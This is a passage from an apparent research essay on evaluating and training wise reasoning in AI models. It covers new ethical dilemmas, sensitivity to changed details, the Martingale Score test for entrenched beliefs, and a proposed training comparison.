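Johnson and colleagues suggest testing AI systems in a similar way. The dilemmas would have to be new, because a model may have read published ones and discussions of them. They would also need enough detail for context to matter. Some should involve choices that AI agents may face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Experts could score the reasoning, and other models could take over some of the scoring if their scores agreed with the experts'.

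A model trained on thousands of thoughtful essays can write a reflection that mentions its limits and everybody's feelings without letting either affect its decision. A harder test would be to leave out an important fact and see whether the model asks for it, or to change one detail of the dilemma and see whether the advice changes accordingly. For instance, the woman's adviser should respond differently on learning that the payment is all she has.

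Another approach is to track how a model's opinion changes while it reasons. Suppose a model usually starts at 70% and ends at 85%, whatever evidence it finds. A rational reasoner who could foresee this would have said 85% at the start, so the predictable rise suggests that the model is reinforcing its initial belief. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this idea to test for entrenched beliefs, both on forecasting questions and on value-laden questions from a Reddit debating forum. Since the test doesn't need a correct answer, it can cover subjects that calibration tests can't. But a model that never changed its opinion would also show no predictable drift, so passing the test doesn't prove that a model is open to correction.

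Evidence that feedback improves wise reasoning as a whole is still missing. Damani's team showed that feedback can make a model more honest about its uncertainty, and Turtel's team showed the same for forecasts, but neither reported testing its models on dilemmas of this kind before and after training. Johnson and colleagues propose ways to train metacognition but don't report a trial of them. One trial could train two copies of a model on the same dilemmas, rewarding one copy for its advice alone and the other only when both its strategy and its advice were sound. Raters not involved in the training could then compare how the two copies handled new dilemmas.
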